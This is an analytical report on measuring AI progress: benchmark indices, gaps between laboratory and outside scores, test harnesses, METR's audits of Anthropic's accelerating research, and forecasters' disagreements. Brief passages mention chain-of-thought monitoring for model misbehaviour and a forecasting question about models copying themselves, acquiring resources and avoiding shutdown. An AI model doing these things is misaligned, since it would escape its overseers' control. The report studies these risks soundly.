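Artificial Analysis replaces tests as models come to do well on them, and each replacement can change every model's score. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 was released in January 2026. Later versions also changed the scores of individual models.

| Change of version | Model | Before | After |
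|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 4.1 (June 2026) | Claude Fable 5 | 64.9 | 60 |
| | GPT-5.5 | About 60 | 55 |
| 4.1 to 4.1.1 (August 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 63 |

The August update kept the same set of tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) only adopted a newer release of one test and replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers, which it said made grading more reliable.

Artificial Analysis announced version 5.0 on 27 October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 led at first with 58, though Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place the next day. If the versions were joined into one series, the top score would fall from 73 in late 2025 to 58 at the launch of version 5.0, in a period when the ECI showed rapid progress. A series based only on version 5.0 isn't possible yet, because few older models have a score. On 2 November, Raschka found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his collection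 that Artificial Analysis covers.

Even within one version, a weighted average of test results is a poor basis for extrapolation. It cannot exceed 100, so its growth has to slow as models master the tests, even if their abilities keep improving at the same rate. The ECI has no maximum, but it also needs new, harder benchmarks to tell the best models apart.

Artificial Analysis has recognised the problem and, alongside version 5.0, launched a Progress Index that places the main language models released since November 2022 on a continuous scale. IT之家 reports that the index's design draws on Epoch AI's ECI. Because the Progress Index uses Artificial Analysis's own evaluations, it could become a useful check on Epoch AI's trend, though an error in the shared method would affect both.

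Version 5.0 also widened the apparent gap between open-weight and proprietary models. It is the first version to place 60% of its weight on tests with private questions or hidden answers. Under version 4.3, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. Under version 5.0, the gap is 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as open, or 26 points if only models whose weights are already published count.

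IT之家 takes this as a sign that developers had optimised their models for public questions. That may be part of the explanation, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimise more aggressively for benchmarks. But version 5.0 also gives more weight to long practical tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at these. Testing the same models on public and private questions of the same kind would separate the two explanations.

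### Where the scores come from

The laboratories supply some of the scores in the ECI but none of those in the Intelligence Index. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks by source, while version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index has nine.

| Source of scores | ECI | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own runs | 13 (22%) | 9 (100%) |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 (54%) | 0 |
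| Reports by the models' developers | 14 (24%) | 0 |

These shares count benchmarks, not individual scores, and do not show how much each benchmark affects a particular model's ECI. Thirteen of the 14 developer-reported benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, date from 2022 or earlier, and Epoch AI uses them to extend the scale down to weaker models. Recent models get nearly everything right on most of them, so they have little effect on the scores of current frontier models. If laboratories exaggerated their early results, the starting point of the long-run ECI trend would be too high and the trend would be too shallow.

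Developers' figures can be higher than those from outside evaluators. Anthropic reported 65% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the science test GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different test settings. It runs GPQA Diamond itself for the ECI. For outside leaderboards, it relies on the benchmarks' creators to verify results submitted by others.

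At least six of the ECI's 59 entries are tests that OpenAI funded or created. Four are versions of FrontierMath, one is GDPval (a set of professional tasks), and one is SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in 2024 but no longer endorses. Epoch AI runs five of the six itself, so OpenAI does not supply those scores, though its part in creating the tests could still give it an advantage. None of the nine tests in version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index comes from a frontier laboratory, though the index included a test based on GDPval until October 2026.

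Artificial Analysis also depends on the laboratories for graders. Language models grade all or part of five tests that make up 60% of the index, and OpenAI models are the only AI graders on four of them, worth 45%. This matters little when the grader only compares an answer with a known solution, but in AA-Briefcase graders judge the quality of analysis and presentation, and they might give higher scores to work that resembles their own. To reduce this bias, Artificial Analysis uses panels of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for that test.

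Google DeepMind paid for the paper behind the ECI, and two of the paper's five authors worked there. Epoch AI's *Overview* says Epoch AI has full rights over the index. The code is public, so anyone who distrusts the developers' figures can refit the model without them.

### The same models on both indices

In July 2026, the two indices ranked three leading models in opposite orders. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports Intelligence Index scores of 61 for Claude Opus 5, 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the ECI, GPT-5.6 Sol came first, followed by Claude Fable 5 at 161 and Claude Opus 5 at 159.

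The differences are too small to mean much. Two ECI points equal less than two months of progress at the recent rate, and the 90% intervals of earlier models are typically wider than two points. Both indices show the three models close together, which is more useful for a timeline than knowing which one is ahead. The indices also emphasize different skills. Claude Opus 5 was particularly strong in analysis and knowledge tasks, and it tied with Claude Fable 5 when Epoch AI counted only software benchmarks.

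This agreement is not fully independent, because both indices have used versions of Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval. A model trained specifically for those tests could rise on both indices.

### Can one number describe a model?

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot capture everything a model can do, but they chose one for simplicity and checked how well it predicted scores. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounted for 81% of the variation in scores. The errors were partly systematic, with Claude models doing better than predicted at coding and worse at identifying places from photographs.

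Epoch AI also found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so models tend to rank in a similar order on different tests. This supports the idea of a general ability, but newer models are better at almost everything, so even tests of unrelated skills would correlate in data covering several years. Correlations among models released at about the same time would be better evidence.

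Critics say that laboratories tune their models for benchmarks. Epoch AI accepts that the ECI may overrate some models as a result, but says that its own tests and outside leaderboards limit the problem. Ho and colleagues looked for the effect by comparing recent benchmarks that laboratories quote in their announcements with ones they do not. Models appeared about 0.12 capability units stronger on the quoted benchmarks, equivalent to roughly two to three months of progress. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison involved only 19 benchmarks and would not detect training that raised scores on both kinds.

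Choosing the benchmarks also involves judgment. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence on the ECI, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Artificial Analysis sets its weights directly, so a buyer who cares only about coding can use the coding score instead of the total. It concedes that its index may not suit every use but claims that no other metric is a more useful summary for comparing language models. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. The software index is probably more relevant than the general one to forecasts of automated AI research, although it uses fewer benchmarks.

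## Do outside tests and academic replications confirm the laboratories' figures?

Composite indices pool scores from many sources, so they cannot show how closely laboratories' figures match those of outside evaluators. That comparison requires a figure from each for the same model on the same test. This report has already mentioned several such pairs, including o3's two results on FrontierMath.

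Two more pairs of scores are for GPT-6 Astra. One comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The other comes from Terminal-Bench 4.0, the test of command-line work in the Intelligence Index, on which Anthropic reported 57.9% for its competitor's model and Artificial Analysis measured 60%.

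| Model and test | Laboratory's figure or settings | Outsider's figure or settings | Likely main reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% (run by ARC Prize) | 62.7% | Harness |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 38.3% | 13.3% | Harness |
| o3, FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% | Computing power |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPQA Diamond | 65% | 55% | Test settings |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LMArena | 2nd place | 32nd place | Different version of the model |
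| GPT-6 Astra, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% (reported by Anthropic) | 60% | Small enough to be chance |
| Anthropic's pace of improvement, compared with its earlier pace | 1.7 times | 1.9 times | METR included newer models |

Differences in harness, settings and computing power explain most of the gap in four of the seven rows. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so a gap of 2.1 points equals about one and a half tasks. All seven gaps have possible explanations other than invented scores.

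Even so, in all five large gaps, the higher figure was obtained on the laboratory's terms. A laboratory can usually choose among several defensible ways to run a test, and it has an incentive to publish the result that favours its model. Its figure is therefore better evidence of what the model can do in favourable conditions than of what it will do when others use it.

The table probably makes laboratories look less reliable than they are, because a large gap attracts press coverage and a close match rarely does. Outsiders have also confirmed laboratory findings other than scores. In August 2025, Vincent Cheng and Thomas Kwa of METR repeated a Google DeepMind study of whether software can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. They found evidence that such monitoring also works on other companies' models.

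Laboratories sometimes make small reporting mistakes. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a change in the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark, but the published scores came from runs without that change. An outsider who followed the description could have got a different score even if neither side had made any other mistake.

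Faulty test questions explain few of the gaps between laboratories' and outsiders' scores, because both usually test models on the same questions. For the same reason, the two can agree closely on a wrong score. The errors in FrontierMath, for example, lowered everyone's scores.

### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize scores a model partly by how few actions it needs compared with people, so Astra's score of 62.7% does not mean that it solved 62.7% of the games. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level.

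OpenAI objected to the ARC-AGI-3 harness in July 2026, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders blamed two features of the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only a record of moves and some brief notes, so the model had to work out the game afresh on every turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

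Bigio and Sanders let the model keep its reasoning and turned on compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses the same two settings in its products.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the explanation. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort in both its Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness, which retains reasoning and uses compaction. The pattern appeared at four of the six levels.

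| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than it did with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. From the 62.7% score alone, a forecaster might conclude that Astra lacked an ability it evidently has when it has access to its earlier reasoning.

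ARC Prize still defends the Standard harness. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fairer, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. ARC Prize now plans to publish both scores, labeled.

Labels don't prevent misleading comparisons if people overlook them. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology site TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. That comparison suggests a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the Standard harness was 55 points.

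A comparison using OpenAI's preferred settings would fall somewhere in between. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with those settings, but that was on the public games, which seem to be easier for it. In the official harness, it scored 13.3% on those games and 7.8% in the main test. If the same ratio held with OpenAI's settings, it would have scored about 22% in the main test, and Astra's gain over it would be about 77 points. This rough estimate suggests that Astra was a large advance whichever harness is used.

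The harness also affects comparisons with people. ARC Prize says that humans can solve every game, which makes any score well below 100% look worse than human. OpenAI estimates from records of human play that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. Both can be true, because a game can be solvable without most people solving it efficiently. By OpenAI's estimate, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10 points below the average tester with OpenAI's settings and 35 points below with the official ones.

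Other companies' models may gain just as much from a different harness. Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the Strands harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. If that result is correct, much of Astra's apparent lead over Claude Opus 5 comes from the test conditions. But the claim advertises the company's own product, so independent replication is especially important.

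A harness can also do some of the work that the test is supposed to measure. ARC Prize tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. For one maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no way to run code. The combined performance may be more relevant to forecasts of what AI systems will do at work, where they can normally use such tools.

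### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to check whether a model can fix real problems in public software projects. OpenAI, which had introduced the benchmark, audited it in February 2026 and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

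That is about 82 problems, or roughly 16% of the whole benchmark. If the tests for these problems rejected every solution written without knowledge of the official one, even a perfect programmer could score only about 84%. The real limit is presumably higher, because some correct solutions happen to pass a faulty test. A model can also pass by reproducing the official solution from its training data, and OpenAI found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems.

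METR found that the software's maintainers would reject about half of the passing solutions, which points to the opposite fault. If a model passes on 80% of the problems, the maintainers might accept its work on only about 40%. METR concludes that the scores may exaggerate how useful agents are without more elicitation or human feedback, so the agents might do better if they could respond to a reviewer's comments.

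The two faults do not cancel out, because they affect different forecasts. OpenAI's audit suggests that models solve some problems for which they get no credit, while METR's study suggests that much of the credited work is not ready to use. Tests that reject working code matter more for forecasting whether AI will be able to write it, while the maintainers' objections matter more for forecasting how much labour AI will save, since somebody has to deal with them before the code is any use.

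A laboratory might have its own reasons to discredit a test, but Epoch AI reached a similar view of this one, rating it "Flawed" in September 2026. OpenAI's complaints about SWE-bench Verified and ARC-AGI-3 therefore had some merit. Laboratories see more of their models' failures than anyone else, so they are good at finding faults that lower their scores. They have less reason to look for faults that raise their scores, though OpenAI's audit did report that models had seen test problems in advance.

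Academic researchers can have experts judge an agent's work instead of using automatic tests. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete the technical work of a study without producing research that experts accept, which a test of coding alone would miss.

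### A survey of 16 employees

Outsiders can rerun a benchmark once a model is on sale, but they need a company's permission to repeat its staff survey or inspect its records. Anthropic has given METR that permission, and METR's reviews of May and November 2026 are the best available checks on a laboratory's claims about automating its own research.

The May review covered Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule anything out.

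METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%, yet Anthropic used the survey to support a claim of very low risk.

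Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not those who had given reassuring answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

Anthropic told METR privately that one of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up. METR therefore considered the published summary inaccurate. It would have been correct to say that fifteen employees put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one had not answered directly. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report and published a second version of its review that allowed for the correction.

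This was a small but real case of misreporting, and METR could identify it only because Anthropic supplied the information. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of those conversations. It also thought the survey's wording might have encouraged low answers. For example, the heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

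METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Claude Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It published this criticism even though Anthropic had a general right to veto the review. Anthropic did not use that right or remove anything from the text.

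Anthropic had argued that its model could not fully automate research. METR objected that AI could still speed up research a great deal while people chose its direction. This objection turned out to matter more than the flaws in the survey, and by November METR had concluded that something like this speedup was happening.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 were on the expected trendline, and that METR's testing was consistent with its conclusions about automated research. Five months later, METR reported that Anthropic's scores had been rising since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate.

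The change is probably due largely to METR's access to unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. That argument is hard to maintain given three newer internal models, which Anthropic finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

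METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic's progress uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and scores that Anthropic supplied. METR could look at sample tasks and question the staff who knew the data best, but its figure is closer to an audit of the company's measurements than to an independent measurement.

| | Review of May 2026 | Assessment of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What METR could examine | The survey questions, an internal review of the risk report and some results of internal monitoring | Scores of unreleased models, sample tasks, data on computing power and staffing, and about 15 interviews |
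| What METR took on trust | Summaries of the follow-up with five employees | Scores supplied by Anthropic, and its decision to withhold a few items as too sensitive |
| What readers cannot check | The private evidence behind the public summaries | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power Anthropic uses for training, which would have been the simplest explanation. Its estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration is much less certain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems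 build better versions of themselves.)

The estimate of the pace has weaknesses too. According to Infobae, METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

Other figures from Anthropic suggest much larger gains. In October's informal polls, employees reported an average 12-fold gain, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Anthropic has also said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024.

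The code figure is difficult to convert into research progress. Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time and every project needed a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding would then only double the number of projects, so an eightfold rise in code would mean that each project used four times as much code. Kwa makes less restrictive assumptions and infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of individual researchers at Anthropic. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. A company's models could also improve more slowly than its researchers' output, for example if experiments have to wait for computing power.

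These figures can all be accurate, because merged code, self-rated productivity and scores on an index are different quantities. Using the 12 or the 8 as the speed of progress in a forecast would be a mistake. At 12 times its earlier pace, Anthropic would make a decade's worth of its former progress in ten months. At METR's estimate, the same progress would take about five years if the pace stayed constant.

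According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and wrote that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company may want to look fast to customers and investors but safe to everyone else. Forecasters should therefore not assume that laboratories' errors always exaggerate progress, because an error in a risk report may well understate it.

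The clearest remaining disagreement is over whether Anthropic has reached one of its own thresholds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating that research rather than from growth in other inputs such as computing power.

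In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

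METR's central estimate of 1.9 is just below two, and its broader range of 1.3 to 3 extends well to either side. The ratio also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much. If progress was faster in an earlier period, the same scores would give a lower ratio. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

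## Have forecasters who share these measurements come closer together?

Every forecaster had access to METR's new time horizons in early 2026, but the forecasts did not all move the same way. Comparing the dates directly would be a mistake because they refer to different events. An Automated Coder has to replace programmers, while AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey has to beat most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It is fairer to compare how far each forecast moved, and whether people who forecast very different dates agree about figures that will soon be known.

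| Forecaster | Event | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Eli Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | "Weakly general AI" | April 2027 (August 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) |

### Same data, same model, different dates

Most of the reasons Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for moving their dates earlier came from METR. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists METR's new test suite, its results for three new models, and a shorter doubling time. Both forecasters had used a doubling time of 5.5 months, which Kokotajlo shortened to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

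That last change is a judgment about what the data mean, and a rough calculation shows that it mattered less than the faster doubling time. In April 2026 the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, about 12 doublings short of three working years and a little over 10 short of one. Reaching the target would take 66 months on Kokotajlo's old settings and 42 on his new ones. The lower target accounts for between a quarter and a third of that difference, depending on which change one makes first, and the faster doubling time accounts for the rest. His full model gives earlier dates than this calculation because it lets the doublings speed up.

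Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and the same data, yet their forecasts for the Automated Coder were a little over two years apart before the update and about two years apart after it. The gap grew relative to the time left, as Lifland's expected wait went from about 1.6 times Kokotajlo's to about 1.9 times in April. METR's figures led both men to expect the Automated Coder sooner, but did little to resolve their disagreement.

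Other forecasters who started from similar material also reached different dates. FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long to arrive as the AI Futures forecasters expected. In a February 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa reduced the AI Futures model to eight settings and got a date of about 2032 for automating 99% of AI research and development, which is a harder milestone than an Automated Coder.

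The Metaculus median moved the other way, getting 16 months later in less than a year while METR's longest horizons grew several times over. This may partly reflect the question's own criteria or a change in who was answering. Whether forecasters appear to have shortened or lengthened their timelines also depends on the starting point. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) noted that the AI Futures forecasters' dates now lay between their original ones and those of late 2025, so they had lengthened their timelines before shortening them. Another forecaster in the discussion first said their view was between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked the numbers and found it was close to Lifland's. Shifts of a few months are probably not worth interpreting.

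The same evidence can also give reasons to raise one probability in a forecast and lower another. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, found a reasonable case that METR's steady trend made full automation of AI research by 2033 more likely. It gave more weight to the absence of unusually fast progress in 2025, which made automation before 2028 less likely.

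### When the choice of source moves the date

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest version of this method, the excess of uplift over one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that this excess doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months.

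With his other settings unchanged, the starting figure makes a large difference.

| Starting uplift | Where it comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

A forecaster who accepts only the outside study would expect the Automated Coder roughly two to two and a half years later than one who believes Anthropic's employees. However, METR thinks its own figures are too low, so a forecaster can trust METR without using 1.04.

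The group's three methods, based on time horizons, revenue and uplift, gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But this agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he chose his uplift settings.

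The August forecasts are also hard to compare with April's. The group decided that its dates would now assume AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Its earlier documents had implied the opposite, though some of the forecasters were already making the new assumption.

### Agreement about the near future

The three groups on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave nearly the same forecast for METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. If AGI comes this century, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, about two decades after each group expected an eight-hour horizon.

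If horizons doubled every seven months for those 20 years, an eight-hour horizon would grow to tens of millions of working years. The panel must therefore expect the trend to slow sharply, or think that AGI depends on things task length does not capture. Its broad definition of AGI may also account for part of the delay. Experts are far from certain of 2050, and the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming that it comes before 2100.

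The question's wording also affects the answer. Panellists had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, so a panellist who expects AGI in 2035 but thinks colleagues will be slow to recognise it should give a later date. According to readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post by the Forecasting Research Institute, the Institute revised the post and the accompanying report after critics objected to how it had presented answers to a similar question about what other people would conclude.

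In both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The averages below cover people who answered both times.

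| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| General public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved, from 0.36 to 0.17, while the gap between superforecasters and the public doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. The public's average forecast stayed roughly the same, and the two groups that probably follow AI more closely converged. The survey doesn't show that outside measurements caused this, since much else happened in those nine months. The averages also don't show that individual forecasts moved in both directions. Among repeat participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

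Some disagreement about timelines begins with disagreement about future benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict faster gains on benchmarks. As results come in, whichever side was wrong about the scores should correct its forecasts. But the article points out that people can also have long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to progress towards that kind of AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland, whose median for AGI was then around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for a timeline of several decades. Erdil used to work at Epoch AI, so his view is unlikely to come from unfamiliarity with evaluators.

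### Supposing that the result is already in

Researchers can more easily study a forecaster's reaction to a result if they ask about it in advance. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in their 2025 pilot survey. Its main question, reported in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), was whether AI progress would speed up threefold before 2029. A threefold speedup meant that effective compute, which counts both additional computing power and better algorithms, would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

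Participants gave a probability, then gave another on the assumption that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No result assumed | 20% | 8% | 12 |
| AI outperforms researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% | 2.5 |

The imagined result closes about four-fifths of the gap, and nearly all of the movement comes from the superforecasters. Based on the medians, it multiplies their odds by about 2.5 and the experts' odds by only 1.03. The experts may have already assumed that AI would reach this level by then. Either way, the groups came together because they gave the result very different weights, without agreeing on how to read it.

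Easier tests would not have had this effect. Both groups thought that a score above human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would tell them little, since many participants already expected one by 2027. One participant suspected that developers would train for the test, even if unintentionally. Another thought that it did not capture novelty and open-ended planning well.

The groups also disagreed about four extreme events, which included a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even when the groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Superforecasters disagreed among themselves about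 whether it meant AGI, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes.

Participants in the pilot survey had to take METR's result as given, so they disagreed about what it implied rather than whether to trust it. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 18 participants, some of whom differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls the percentages only suggestive.

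### An evaluator's verdict on dangerous abilities

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier project that tested reactions to an evaluator's own verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023 as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The project concerned the risk of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, rather than the date of any AI milestone.

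The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts who had all put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in its wider circle recommended most of the eleven concerned participants. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the work, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, during which they had to summarise that person's views.

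After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three credited growing attention to AI risk from governments and the public. Both sides could describe each other's arguments fairly well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

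The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. Out of about 250 ideas, the question most likely to bring the sides together was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, this question was expected to reduce disagreement the most.

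Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the effect with the pair in the middle of the range, to whom they gave the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the evaluator finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that it finds them | 15% | 31.5% | |

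A finding of dangerous abilities would widen this pair's gap by a third, because Yael would become more worried and Blake would hardly react. They would move closer only if there were no such finding. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the two estimates of the finding's probability into a single figure of 22% and calculate an expected gap of 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than before. Weighting the table's rounded gaps by that probability gives 21.7 points.

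Almost all of that narrowing comes from the combined calculation's assumption that the alarming result is less likely than Yael thinks. She gives that result a 31.5% chance, and it would raise her forecast to 30.5%. Otherwise her forecast would fall to 19.4%. By her own estimates these average to 22.9%, her current forecast, so it falls in the combined calculation only because of the lower probability. The evaluator would correct her expectation about the test, but the two forecasters would still disagree about what the abilities mean.

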